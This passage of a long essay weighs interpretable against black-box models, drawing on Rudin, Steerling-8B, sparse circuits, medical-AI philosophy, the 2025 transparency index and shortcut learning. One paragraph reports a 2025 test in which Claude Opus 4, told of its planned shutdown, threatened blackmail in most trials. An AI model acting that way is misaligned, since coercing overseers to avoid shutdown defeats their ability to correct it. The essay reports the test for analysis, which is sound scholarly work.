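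The newest networks are a more serious challenge. Rudin wrote in 2025 that complex neural networks had made no progress on many noisy problems because they could not. Since then, *Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction* (2026) has reported that TabPFN-3, another tabular foundation model, beat CatBoost on 13 of 14 loan-default datasets. Both models are black boxes, so the result doesn't directly show that a readable model would lose. But if additive models only tie with CatBoost, as in the heart study, a network that beats CatBoost this regularly may beat them too. The question would then be whether its lead is large enough to matter to a lender, which is the same as asking how large $\varepsilon$ should be.

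Some models designed to be readable may be hard to read in practice. Koike (2026), in *BAM*, argues that the plots for pairs of facts are often so jagged that practitioners cannot interpret them or check them against what they know. Koike's alternative forces every such plot into a simple hump. On six benchmarks, it was about as accurate as standard additive models and approached the accuracy of those with unrestricted pair terms. So even among additive models, which people can read in principle, there is a small trade-off between accuracy and readability in practice.

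### Why organisations choose black boxes anyway

Scorecards often do nearly as well as black-box models but are rarely used, which Rudin attributes mainly to money. A company can charge for every prediction from a secret model, but hardly anyone would pay for three rules that fit in a sentence. The company also doesn't bear the harm when a wrong score keeps someone in prison longer. Readable models also take more work to build. Finding the best short list of rules is a hard computational problem, and someone who knows the field has to decide what counts as readable there.

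People also build black boxes partly out of habit. In 2018 the credit-scoring company FICO ran a contest that told entrants to build a black box and then explain it. A team that included Rudin entered an additive model instead. It performed as well as the black boxes and won a prize.

Rudin proposes a rule that nobody may use a black box for certain high-stakes decisions if an equally accurate readable model exists. A weaker version would only require companies to report how well readable models do on the same task. The weaker rule looks easier to enforce, because the stronger one invites disputes over what "equally accurate" means. A company could defend its black box by showing that it is more accurate by a tenth of a percentage point. Neither rule would end secrecy, because a company could still keep a readable model secret.

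### Images and language

Rudin accepts that enormously complex networks dominate computer vision and language processing, and does not claim that a short rule can recognise a face or write an essay. Rudin attributes the networks' dominance to the lack of noise in those fields. If a photograph contains a chair, it always will, whereas two loans with identical files can have different outcomes.

This explanation works better for photographs than for text. The next word of a sentence is often unpredictable, so a language model's training task is noisy, yet large networks do it far better than any simple method. Two other parts of the theory can account for this. First, the number of training examples $n$ is in the denominators of the formula above, so with trillions of words the effect of noise almost disappears. Second, simple models cannot closely approximate the complex ones, because no short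 list of rules captures grammar, facts and style together. The case for readable models is therefore strongest where the data are limited and noisy and each column already means something to a person. Speech and images don't meet the last condition, since a single sound sample or pixel means nothing by itself.

For images, Rudin suggests building part of the reasoning into the network. A prototype network compares parts of a new picture with parts of training pictures and adds up the similarities to reach its answer. For example, it may classify a bird as a clay-coloured sparrow because the head and throat resemble those of known clay-coloured sparrows. Rudin reports that these networks are about as accurate as the ordinary ones they came from. The comparison is a step in the calculation rather than a post hoc explanation. However, the network also learns what counts as similar, and that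 part remains hard to read.

### Steerling-8B

Guide Labs has tried something comparable with language. In February 2026 it released Steerling-8B, a model with about eight billion weights. Most language models write one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Steerling-8B starts with a block of 64 blanks and fills them in, beginning with the ones it predicts with the most confidence. It learned to handle missing words by training on text with many blanks, so researchers can use a blank as a sensible baseline when they measure how much each word of a prompt affected the answer.

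The main novelty is a layer just before the output. It rebuilds the network's internal state $h$ as a sum of three parts:

$$h = \hat{k} + \hat{u} + \varepsilon$$

Here $\hat{k}$ combines about 33,000 labelled concepts, such as state elections or Mediterranean cuisine, and $\hat{u}$ combines about 100,000 unlabelled concepts that the model develops in training. The symbol $\varepsilon$, which earlier stood for a tolerance, is now the remainder. Because the output layer only multiplies and adds, each token's score is exactly the sum of contributions from at most 160 individual concepts and the remainder. The company built an automatic system to supply the labels, which tagged more than a trillion tokens of training text.

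Guide Labs trained Steerling-8B on 1.35 trillion tokens. The table compares the model's average benchmark scores with those of models of similar size from 2023 to early 2025. The compute figures come from *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026), Guide Labs' summary of its longer report.

| Model | Training compute, relative to Steerling-8B | Average score, base model | Average score after instruction training |
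|---|---|---|---|
| Steerling-8B | 1 | 51.6 | 33.6 |
| LLaMA2 7B | about 2 | 48.2 | 27.9 |
| DeepSeek 7B | about 2 | 49.3 | 37.4 |
| LLaDA 8B | about 2 | 61.8 | 54.7 |
| OLMo 2 7B | about 4 | 67.3 | 51.7 |
| Gemma 1 7B | about 5 | 60.4 | – |
| LLaMA3 8B | about 16 | 60.0 | 55.4 |

The company's conclusion that a model can be both interpretable and competitive is generous. LLaDA, which also fills in blanks, is ten points ahead with about twice the computing, and the gap doubles after instruction training. Some of this may be due to the training data, which Madsen and colleagues admit contained too little mathematics and code. They also trained much smaller models with and without the concept layer, and they report that the layer lowers performance by a small, fixed amount regardless of model size. But the layer made up about 89% of the weights in the smallest of these models, so the comparison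 may not predict the loss at full size well.

For each piece of output, Guide Labs' system retrieves the most similar passages from about 11 billion chunks of training text. In their report, Madsen and colleagues state that this shows similarity, not causation. That is a more careful claim than the company made in its earlier announcement, *Steerling-8B* (February 2026), where it promised to trace output to the training data that "drove" it.

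### Do the labelled concepts drive the output?

A forum post about *Steerling-8B* raises a more basic objection to how Guide Labs trains the model's activations to match the labels. The post compares this with "The Most Forbidden Technique", a nickname for training a model against the tool used to inspect it. The result could be a model that looks interpretable even though the labelled concepts have no causal effect on its decisions.

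The objection fails if it means that the concepts do nothing. Guide Labs had already reported that more than 84% of the contribution to each token came through the concept layer, and that removing the remainder had only a small effect on several benchmarks. The concepts also lie on the path to the output, so changing a concept's activation in that layer changes the token scores by an amount that anyone can calculate in advance.

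The objection that the labels may be misleading is harder to dismiss. The 84% includes the unlabelled concepts, which nobody has named in advance. Madsen and colleagues also describe concept leakage, in which a concept labelled "sports" might carry hidden information about gender. They use several training penalties to discourage leakage and overlap, but their measure of overlap between the labelled and unlabelled parts rose from 1.5 to 2.9 during instruction training. Attempts to steer the model give mixed evidence. In an early version, roughly a third of the concepts tested never activated, however strongly the researchers pushed the model towards them. Extra training improved the results, but the combined score for strength and fluency was 1.148, no better than the 1.156 the early version achieved when researchers simply asked for the topic in the prompt.

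Even accurate labels would explain only the model's last step. Someone could learn that the concept "state elections" raised the score of a word, but not why billions of weights earlier in the model had activated that concept. Madsen and colleagues say they don't claim the entire model is understandable.

### Networks with most of their connections removed

Researchers at OpenAI have tried to make the earlier steps readable too. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao and colleagues trained small language models while forcing nearly all the weights to be zero, so that each neuron had only a few connections. They then removed the parts a model did not need for a particular task and studied the circuit that remained.

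One task was to close a piece of quoted text in Python code with the same kind of quotation mark, single or double, that opened it. In the circuit for this task, one neuron detects quotation marks and another distinguishes single from double. A later step copies that information to the place where the closing mark belongs. A person can follow the whole calculation. For a set of such tasks, the circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted text equally well.

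Gao and colleagues estimate that their sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing as ordinary models of equal ability, and they had trouble keeping the models readable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights. They also report early attempts to use a sparse model to explain an existing ordinary one. This would avoid some of the extra computing but would bring back the question of whether the explanation matches the model it describes.

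So far, then, making a language model readable has meant making it less capable. But a bank doesn't need a language model to decide who gets a loan, and if it uses one where a scorecard would work as well, it has chosen to make its decisions opaque.

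## The case that unreadable weights are the wrong target

Amodei wants researchers to make opaque models readable and Rudin wants developers to replace them, but both treat inscrutability as a central problem. Several philosophers and some critics of the AI industry disagree. The philosophers argue that people should judge a system, like a medicine, by how well it performs in tests, even if no one can follow its calculations. The critics argue that the harmful kind of opacity is secrecy, which companies could end by publishing what they already know.

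### Medicines that worked before anyone knew why

Doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century before anyone understood how it relieves pain, and they still aren't certain why lithium steadies moods. In 2019 the philosopher Alex John London used these examples to argue that opaque AI would be nothing new in medicine. London contrasts doctors with structural engineers, who can explain why a bridge will stand because they know nearly all the causes involved. Doctors know far fewer, and plausible explanations have misled them. Surgeons long treated breast cancer by removing as much tissue as possible, on the theory that this would stop the cancer from coming back. Clinical trials eventually showed the theory was false.

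London concludes that in medicine careful testing is better evidence than an explanation. A network finds associations rather than causes, so even a complete account of its calculations might not tell a doctor how to make a patient better. A less accurate model also misses more diseases. *The Virtues of Interpretable Medical AI* (Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard, 2022) quotes London's verdict, in reply, that "a blanket preference for simpler models is simply a lethal prejudice".

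London argues that regulators should approve a black-box system only for the specific tasks on which tests have shown it to be accurate, much as they approve a drug for particular conditions. London also wants developers to test the system on data from varied places and find out where it starts to fail. Before doctors rely on it, a trial should compare it with existing care and measure patients' health as well as correct diagnoses. Checks on its accuracy should continue afterwards.

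London also responds to a case that supporters of readable models often cite as a dangerous error, in which a model rated pneumonia patients with asthma as low-risk. The rating was correct, because hospitals sent asthma patients straight to intensive care and they seldom died. The model could predict who was likely to die under usual care, but using it to decide who needed intensive care would be dangerous. London concludes that a model's use should match its data. That's fair, but researchers knew to ask about the use only because a readable model had shown them the pattern.

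Hatherley and colleagues object that accuracy doesn't guarantee any benefit to patients, because doctors may ignore an accurate system. People often reject an algorithm's advice even when it would help them, and they do this more if they are experts, have seen it make a mistake, or find it opaque. Some doctors also care less about accuracy than London assumes. One pathologist told researchers that a tool for pointing out suspicious areas "doesn't have to be very accurate", because the pathologist would look at those areas anyway.

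This is a good objection to choosing models by accuracy alone, but London's trials would already account for it. If doctors ignored the system, their patients would do no better, and the trial would show that. Grote (2023) criticises London on other grounds in *The Allure of Simplicity* but gives London credit for asking about patients' health. A trial could then settle the disagreement by giving some clinics a readable system and others a more accurate black box. In 2022 Hatherley and colleagues found little evidence that even the most accurate medical AI had improved patients' health, which means few systems had met London's standard.

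### What people want when they ask for interpretability

Krishnan (2020) goes further in *Against Interpretability* and questions whether there is a black box problem at all. One of Krishnan's two arguments is that "interpretability" has no precise meaning when applied to algorithms, so nobody can check whether a technical feature, such as having few rules, makes a model interpretable.

The models described so far support this. Anyone can work through Rudin's three rules by hand, but not through Steerling-8B, which its makers call interpretable because of its concept layer. ARC's standard is to deduce a model's accuracy from its weights, and nobody has come close to meeting it for a model of that size. That standard is precise, though, so "interpretable" can have an exact meaning if people agree on one.

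Krishnan's other argument is that people usually want interpretability as a means to another goal, such as justifying a decision or avoiding discrimination. If they describe the lack of interpretability as the problem, they have mistaken one possible solution for the problem itself and may overlook better ones. Suppose a bank wants to know whether its loan model treats men and women alike. It could compare the model's decisions on pairs of applications that differ only in the applicant's sex, without examining the weights. Krishnan therefore recommends that people discuss the goal itself instead of interpretability wherever possible.

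This is sensible advice, but how much it reduces the need for interpretability depends on the goal. Comparing decisions can reveal that a bank treats a group unfairly, but it won't necessarily show why the bank refused a particular applicant. It is even less useful to a developer who wants to rule out a dangerous behaviour that has never occurred. Krishnan claims only that alternatives to interpretability exist in many cases, which seems right.

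### Computational reliabilism

Reliabilism, an older idea in the theory of knowledge, holds that a belief is justified if the process that produced it usually produces true beliefs, even if the believer can't explain that process. For example, people trust their eyesight without knowing optics. *Beyond transparency* (Durán, 2025) applies this idea to algorithms and calls the result computational reliabilism. On this view, a person is justified in believing an algorithm's output if and only if the algorithm is reliable, meaning that its outputs are true most of the time.

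A good track record is not enough for Durán, because the algorithm must also tend to be right across a suitable range of future cases. People can judge this from what Durán calls reliability indicators, which come in three types:

- **Technical performance.** This covers accuracy and error rates, but also how developers collected the data and whether they tested the algorithm on unfamiliar cases.
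- **Scientific practice.** The algorithm should draw on accepted theories and on the knowledge of experts in the field.
- **Social acceptance.** Other people should be able to debate the results, repeat them and reject them.

Durán's main example shows why accuracy alone does not make a network reliable. In 2016 the computer scientists Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang trained a network to tell criminals from non-criminals by their faces, using about 1,850 identity photographs. Given a random photograph from each group, the network would rank the criminal's as more criminal 95.4% of the time. When Wu and Zhang trained it again with random labels, its accuracy fell to 48%, so it had not simply memorised the pictures. Durán still calls the network unreliable, because whether someone is a criminal depends on laws and social conditions, and no accepted science connects it to the distance between a person's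 eyes.

Durán adds that looking inside the network would not have exposed the problem, because an account of how it measured faces would only confirm that it measured them well. This argument is less convincing. If the two sets of photographs differed in some way unrelated to crime, the network may have learned a shortcut, and identifying that shortcut would have discredited the result at once. Durán partly concedes this in a footnote, accepting that a post hoc explanation could in principle show that the network used nothing scientifically relevant.

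A stronger example is the Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine that gave patients massive overdoses because of faulty software. Its makers had not tested the software thoroughly, its error messages were cryptic, and it had no backup safety mechanism. Durán counts these as signs of unreliability, and an outsider could have noticed them without studying the calculations. The machine ran ordinary code that programmers could read, but this did not protect the patients.

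Grote objects that computational reliabilism is too vague to use. In 2021 Durán and Karin Jongsma listed four conditions for trusting medical AI, but set no minimum for any of them: validation, checks that it still works when conditions vary, a history of successes and failures, and expert knowledge. They also defined a reliable system as one that is more likely to be right than an unreliable one, so a model could qualify by being slightly better than a bad predecessor. The 2025 definition avoids that comparison, but "most of the time" could still mean 51%. Durán admits that the account doesn't settle what to do when indicators conflict.

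Doboszewski and Elder (2026) offer a more definite condition in *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging*, arguing that astronomers can trust an opaque algorithm, but only where other methods provide independent checks on its results. The Event Horizon Telescope, a network of radio telescopes around the world, collects data faster than astronomers can analyse them. Its 2024 image of the black hole in the galaxy M87 used observations from 2018. Machine learning could speed up the work, but the data are so sparse that many different images would fit them, and an algorithm might choose the wrong one for reasons nobody can see. If independent checks exist, Doboszewski and Elder see little need to make the algorithm interpretable.

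They also found one kind of opacity that does cause trouble. Astronomers use simulations of hot plasma to study Sagittarius A*, the black hole at the centre of our galaxy, but they don't fully understand why the simulations succeed in some respects and fail in others. A machine learning algorithm that relied on these simulations could inherit their errors, and making the algorithm readable would not correct them.

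The condition about independent checks also applies well outside astronomy. A doctor can often check a machine's diagnosis with a biopsy, but a judge who keeps someone in jail because of a high risk score never learns whether that person would have committed another crime. Testing is therefore a much better substitute for understanding in the doctor's case than in the judge's.

### Test results describe the past

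Every test uses data from a particular time and place, and a system may do worse elsewhere or later. This is called dataset shift. *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making* (Hatherley, 2025) describes several causes. A hospital may install new record-keeping software that formats the same information differently. Wealthier people, who tend to have different diseases, may move into a poor neighbourhood. A celebrity may announce a rare diagnosis, leading many more people to ask their doctors about it.

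Grote thinks London's comparison with drugs doesn't hold. If a drug trial includes all the relevant groups of patients, people often assume that the drug will work about as well in other hospitals, but an AI system may fail at another hospital in the same city. One system for detecting diabetic eye disease had outperformed expert eye doctors during development but could not grade many of the images from a hospital in Thailand because the lighting there was poor. Durán accepts that an algorithm may be reliable in only one place and gives the example of Watson for Oncology, an IBM system for recommending cancer treatments. When hospitals in South Korea and Denmark tried it, only a fraction of its recommendations matched those of local doctors.

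These cases show that test results from one place can mislead people in another, but not that reading the weights would have helped. The Thai hospital's problem was its lighting, which a trial there revealed. Grote acknowledges that transparency is neither necessary nor sufficient for a model to work in new conditions, and that more varied training data might be enough. However, medical datasets tend to be small and contain too many misleading patterns for developers to remove them all. Knowing which patterns a model relies on would then be valuable, because someone could predict where it would fail before it harmed a patient.

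Developers usually respond to dataset shift by retraining the model on newer data. Hatherley argues that this creates another problem, update opacity, in which even experts cannot say why an updated model gives a different output than the previous version did for the same case. For example, a doctor might enter a patient's symptoms and history and get one diagnosis, then enter the same information for another patient after an update and get a different one. The newer diagnosis isn't necessarily better, because an update can improve a model on average while making it worse for some patients.

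Updates also disrupt what users have learned about when to trust a system. Hatherley cites experiments in which the joint performance of people and machines dropped sharply after an update and recovered only as the users adjusted. One remedy is to measure how compatible the new version is with the old one:

$$C = \frac{\text{cases that both versions get right}}{\text{cases that the old version got right}}$$

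Suppose the old version gets 900 of 1,000 test cases right and the new version gets 930. If the new version is right on only 850 of the original 900, then $C$ is about 94%. The update fixed 80 mistakes but introduced 50 new ones, in cases where doctors had good reason to trust the system. Developers can calculate $C$ from inputs and outputs alone, so they can reduce some of the harm without understanding the model. But a doctor can't use $C$ to decide which version to believe about a particular patient.

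### When the doctor and the machine disagree

Suppose a specialist recommends one treatment and a network recommends another. Two colleagues who disagreed could ask each other for reasons, but the network provides none that the specialist can examine. Hatherley calls this the reconciliation problem and credits Krishnan with raising it.

Reliabilists can reply that the specialist should defer to whichever of the two is more reliable. Hatherley answers that usually nobody knows which one that is. The network may do better across the whole population while the doctor does better with elderly patients or with one rare disease. The patient may belong to several such groups, and there may be no obvious reason to choose one comparison over the others. Hatherley adds that studies claiming a machine outperforms experts have typically turned out to be exaggerated or misleading, a judgement based on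 the evidence up to early 2025. As systems improve, more disputes may have a clear answer, but a machine that is better on average can still be wrong about a particular patient.

An obvious objection is that people are black boxes too. Experts change their minds without telling anyone, and Hatherley and colleagues quote the philosopher John Zerilli and co-authors, who point out that people often invent reasons for their decisions afterwards. Hatherley replies that human experts can at least answer questions, that small changes in what they know don't usually change their advice wildly, and that a single machine can affect millions of decisions. The first point is the weakest, because an invented answer may reassure a colleague without being true.

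Grote's position is between the two sides. Like Krishnan, Grote thinks opacity matters only when it prevents people from achieving some purpose, but argues that in medicine it threatens two important ones: making sure that a model works in new places and helping doctors use it to make good decisions. A doctor who doesn't know what a prediction depends on can't easily tell when to overrule it. Many experiments have found that faulty machine diagnoses mislead doctors, and that junior doctors tend to defer to the machine.

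Doctors do make mistakes when they rely on systems they can't see into, but the evidence that seeing inside would prevent those mistakes is mixed, so the claim that opacity harms joint decisions is only partly supported. In 2023 Grote knew of no study that had tested the benefits of post hoc explanations for medical professionals in realistic clinical settings. Hatherley cites a case in which people made worse decisions with an explanation than with the black box alone. Grote mentions an experiment in which people struggled to notice errors even in quite simple readable models because they had too much information to take in.

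### Secrecy is a decision

In *The Black Box Myth*, the writer and artist Salvaggio (2025) argues that AI companies use the mystery of neural networks to make their products seem awe-inspiring and to draw attention away from things they could easily explain. Salvaggio accepts that nobody can follow how a network's weights combine and calls interpretability a real and fascinating area of research. But a company knows what data it collected, how it judged their quality, and whether it alters users' text before the model receives it. It also knows the system prompt, the instructions it gives the model before each conversation, which users often can't see.

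Salvaggio's best example is Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI. Musk had promised an AI that would seek the truth about the universe. In Salvaggio's account, Grok was a standard language model whose distinctive character came from a line in its system prompt telling it to provide "truthful and based insights" ("based" is internet slang for boldly unconventional). Nobody needed to interpret any weights to understand that. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, has compared AI to the human brain, because people can follow rules and explain their decisions even though nobody understands their neurons. Salvaggio replies that outsiders don't know which rules the AI is following, which he calls "just a policy decision" rather than a black box.

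This argument predates chatbots. In the 2015 book *The Black Box Society*, the legal scholar Frank Pasquale described how search, finance and credit scoring companies hid their methods with locks and passwords, confidentiality law, and deliberate complexity. The COMPAS risk score is a similar case. Doboszewski and Elder note that it is a black box because its owner keeps it secret, and that its documentation suggests it is not too complicated to understand. Burrell's 2016 scheme also includes secrecy, but it only partly supports Salvaggio, because Burrell focused mostly on the inscrutability that would remain once the secrecy ended.

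### How much companies disclose

The best measure of this secrecy is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which researchers at Stanford and other institutions have published since 2023. A foundation model, such as the one behind a chatbot, is a large model that people can adapt to many uses. In the latest edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators. Of these, 34 cover the resources used to build a model, such as data and computing power, 30 cover the model and its release, and 36 cover how people use it and its effects.

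Seven companies prepared reports on themselves. The researchers compiled the other six reports from public information, with help from an AI agent. Two researchers scored each indicator separately and agreed 89.4% of the time. Each company could then challenge its score or disclose more, which raised the average score by almost ten points.

The final average was 40.69 out of 100. IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history, while xAI and the image-generation company Midjourney scored 14. The table shows how much the results varied by topic.

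| Topic | Average | Highest | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size, content and availability of training data | 15% | IBM, 100% | Eight companies, 0% |
| How the company acquired its data | 31% | IBM, 100% | Midjourney, Mistral and xAI, 0% |
| Risks and how the company tested for them | 32% | IBM, 100% | Alibaba, Midjourney, Mistral and xAI, 0% |
| How the model should behave, including its system prompt | 67% | AI21 Labs, Anthropic and IBM, 100% | Mistral, 0% |
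| Acceptable uses | 69% | Anthropic, 100% | Meta, 40% |

The average rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell in 2025. Some companies did become more secretive. AI21 Labs, for example, stopped disclosing how much computing power it used for training. But Wan and colleagues also replaced 55 of the indicators and made others stricter, so nobody can tell how much of the drop reflects a change in the companies. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) gives a clearer sign of growing secrecy: only 30% of the companies contacted agreed to submit reports, compared with 74% a year earlier.

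These results support Salvaggio's claim about data better than the claim about system prompts. Most companies disclose very little about their training data, but the three companies with full marks for model behaviour must each have published a default system prompt for at least one product. The results also support the idea that secrecy is a choice, since IBM earned every available point for disclosing its resources while Midjourney and Mistral earned none. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* concludes that a company's score depends mainly on how much it cares about transparency, rather than on industry-wide incentives. Still, copyright lawsuits give companies a reason to hide their data sources, and some lawmakers now require partial disclosure.

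Secrecy also undermines the case for judging models by their performance. Twelve of the 13 companies published test results for their models' abilities, but only AI21 Labs and IBM released the code and prompts outsiders would need to repeat the tests. Only four tested for risks before release and published the results when the model came out. None adequately disclosed how much its test questions overlapped with its training data, so a high score might partly reflect memorisation. Durán's third type of indicator requires that others can check results, and by that standard few of these companies have given the public good grounds to call their models reliable.

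### What full disclosure would leave unread

Ending secrecy would not make any weights readable. ARC's 432-weight network is fully public, and it remains unexplained. IBM's Granite 3.3 has public weights and the highest disclosure score to date, but nobody can follow its calculations in full. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) describes a Swiss public consortium that released the weights, data and training code of a national model. Anyone can use these to examine how the consortium built the model, but they don't explain how it reaches a particular answer.

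Companies can also publish a model's weights and keep almost everything else secret. DeepSeek and Alibaba do this for their main models, and they scored only 32 and 26 on the index. Mozilla looked at 16 notable open releases and found that none included the training data information that the Open Source Initiative's definition requires. An outside researcher can study such a model's weights for years without finding out which books or websites it was trained on.

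Salvaggio downplays inscrutability by claiming that people already know how language models work. On this account, the models associate words with one another and most often output whatever appears most often in their training data. Amodei and many other researchers would dispute this. The small OpenAI model described earlier matched each closing quotation mark to the opening one, and it would often have been wrong if it had simply used the more common mark. Wan and colleagues also note that models have reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which sets new problems each year, and this is hard to explain by word frequency alone.

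Matching quotation marks are themselves a common pattern, as Salvaggio could reply, but if "pattern" covers any rule that a model might learn, the claim no longer identifies which rules it did learn. Salvaggio's own example has the same problem. In a 2025 test of Claude Opus 4, Anthropic invented a company whose engineer planned to shut the model down and was apparently having an affair. The model threatened blackmail in 84% of trials. Salvaggio says that it was following statistical patterns set up by the prompt, which left it only two options. But the same explanation would fit the other 16% of trials, and it would have fitted equally well if the percentages had been reversed. Publishing the prompt and the training data would help explain why blackmail was a likely response, but finding out why the trials differed would probably require looking inside the model.

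## Whether opacity makes models unreliable

Neural networks commonly fail by doing well in tests and badly in use, often because their training data contained a misleading pattern or because the test cases were too similar to the training data. Opacity seldom causes these errors, but it can hide them.

One way to judge how much opacity contributed is by how people found the fault. Opacity is largely to blame if they had to look inside the model, and less so if they only had to try the model at another hospital.

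### The asthma rule

In the mid-1990s, a large research project tested whether machine learning could predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit those patients and treat the rest at home. Caruana, Lou and colleagues report in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015) that neural networks were the most accurate models. On one dataset, given a patient who died and one who survived, the network assigned the higher risk to the former 86% of the time, compared with 77% for logistic regression.

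The project also tried a less accurate model made of if-then rules that people could read. One of its rules was that asthma lowers a pneumonia patient's risk of dying, which is the pattern London discussed. The pattern reflected the intensive care that patients with asthma received, so it didn't show which patients could safely be sent home.

A readable model trained on the same data as the neural network revealed the fault. Nobody found it in the network itself. Caruana and colleagues reason that if the rule-based system had learned the pattern, "certainly the neural nets had learned it, too". They are probably right, since logistic regression had also learned it, but they don't report that anyone checked.

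It would have been easy to check the network by changing the asthma entry in a patient's record from "no" to "yes" and seeing whether the predicted risk fell. The dataset that Caruana and colleagues later reused has 46 facts about each patient, so a program could have tested every fact this way. A doctor would still have had to review the results and notice that the one for asthma made no sense, but a doctor has to do that with a readable model too.

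The researchers also knew several ways to repair the network, such as retraining it without the asthma patients' data. They still chose logistic regression because they couldn't tell what else the network had learned. If pregnant women had also received extra care, for example, the network might recommend sending them home. Opacity didn't harm any patients in this case, but it kept the researchers from being sure the network was safe, so the project gave up some accuracy.

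Their caution looks justified. When Caruana and colleagues fitted an additive model to one of the old datasets, its graphs showed the asthma pattern and two others that the original project had missed. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also seemed to lower the risk, perhaps because patients with those conditions got care earlier. The additive model was about as accurate as the neural networks had been on the same data, so by 2015 the project would no longer have had to choose between accuracy and readability.

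### Chest X-rays and the letters on them

Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, several groups reported networks that could detect the disease on chest X-rays. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (2020; journal version 2021), DeGrave, Janizek and Lee trained networks in the same way to find out what the networks learned. The 408 X-rays of COVID-19 patients came from figures in scientific publications and other online sources, while the 112,120 X-rays of other patients came from a single American hospital. Any consistent difference between the two sets of images, such as in cropping or labelling, therefore predicted the diagnosis perfectly.

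The networks did very well on new X-rays from these sources, but lost half of their predictive performance on X-rays from hospitals around Valencia, Spain. Simpler models had the same problem, so the size of the network was not the cause.

Testing at a new site showed that something was wrong but didn't identify the cause. To find it, DeGrave and colleagues used saliency maps, which are heat maps of the pixels that most affect a prediction. Computing them requires access to the network's internal workings. The maps often highlighted areas outside the lungs, including the image edges, the shoulders and the letters that mark the left or right side of the body. This suggested which cues to test, and the team tested the letters using only the network's inputs and outputs. Swapping the letters between an X-ray of a COVID-19 patient and one of another patient changed the predictions much more than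 swapping random patches of the same size usually did.

DeGrave and colleagues also warn that testing at a new site may not reveal every shortcut, because some shortcuts work in more than one place. Patient position differed between COVID-19 and other X-rays in a similar way in both datasets, so a network that relied on it could pass the test in Spain. They conclude that only a minority of the networks' performance came from real signs of disease. The possibility that an external test will miss a shortcut is a strong argument for looking inside a model.

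But people can also find shortcuts by examining the data before they train a model on it. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes "detectives", classifiers that each detect one irrelevant property, such as sharpness or contrast. If a detective can tell the COVID-19 X-rays in a dataset from the others, the dataset contains a shortcut. The detectives found sharpness and contrast shortcuts in COVIDx, a public dataset from computer scientists, but not in three datasets curated by medical professionals.

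The faulty networks probably harmed few patients. DeGrave told Imaging Technology News that clinical use was likely "rare or nonexistent", although several hospitals had installed at least one of the models, possibly only for research. The greater harm was wasted work. A review one year into the pandemic found a lack of models fit for clinical use, and *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* identifies shortcuts as a major reason.

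### Equal on the test, different in use

In both cases the shortcut helped on the training data, so almost any well-trained model would have learned it. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) describes a problem that can arise even when the data contain a good solution. A training procedure is underspecified if it could return many different models that do equally well on held-out data. Rudin welcomes having many good models because some of them may be readable. But these models can behave very differently on new kinds of data, and the procedure picks one arbitrarily.

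Researchers trained 50 copies of an image-recognition network on the same photographs with the same settings, changing only the random numbers used in training. On the standard test, the copies' accuracy averaged 75.9%, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the same photographs, the average fell to 19.7% and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points. A copy's accuracy on the standard test barely predicted its accuracy on the pixelated versions.

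D'Amour and colleagues found the same thing in a medical system designed for real use. They trained ten copies of a network that detects diabetic eye disease and tested them on images from five types of camera, one of which was absent from the training data. The copies' accuracy varied more on the unfamiliar camera than on the standard test. Two copies' predicted risks matched the actual rates of disease almost equally well on the four familiar cameras, but how well they matched differed clearly on the fifth. A clinic with the fifth camera could not have used the standard test results to tell which copy it had.

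Opacity alone doesn't explain this problem, since readable models have it too. One example in the paper by D'Amour and colleagues is a polygenic risk score, which adds up the effects of many genetic variants. Scores built from different but closely related variants did about equally well for British people, but their performance there barely predicted how well they worked for others. A reader can see every weight in such a score and still not know which ones will hold in another population. Someone who understood all ten networks could presumably choose the best one, but D'Amour and colleagues told them apart with stress tests, which feed a model unusual inputs and look only at its outputs.

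### Explanations and unknown shortcuts

DeGrave and colleagues had good reason to suspect shortcuts, because the two sources of X-rays were visibly different. An engineer who receives a finished model may not suspect them. *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) tested whether explanations would help such an engineer.

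They trained networks on images to which they had added a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background as a cue. In one set of hand X-rays, for example, the tag appeared on every image of a child before puberty. They counted a network as faulty if adding the cue to other images switched its answer to the category paired with that cue more than 85% of the time. Then they tried three kinds of post hoc explanation: heat maps of important pixels, scores for the influence of concepts chosen by a person, and rankings of the training images that mattered most to a prediction.

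The heat maps and concept scores could reveal a visible cue if the inspector already suspected it. Otherwise, none of the methods reliably distinguished faulty networks from sound ones. Blur was hard to detect even when the inspector was looking for it. The heat maps also gave false alarms, often highlighting the tag in networks that didn't rely on it.

Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model, whether they would recommend a network that identified dog breeds. The scale ran from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). People who had received no warning about misleading cues gave faulty networks a median of 4 without an explanation and 3 with any of the explanations. The explanations made them more hesitant, but only people who had both a warning and the concept scores rejected the faulty networks, with a median of 2.

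These methods are several years old, and researchers disagreed about them even then. The subtitle of *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) suggests that some post hoc explanations "may be effective" for finding unknown shortcuts. But if the inspector has to suspect the cue in advance, an explanation adds little to an audit that only queries the model. Anyone who suspects the tag can paste it onto 100 other X-rays and count how many answers change. Adebayo and colleagues used this kind of test to decide which networks were faulty.

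### What clinicians do with a heat map

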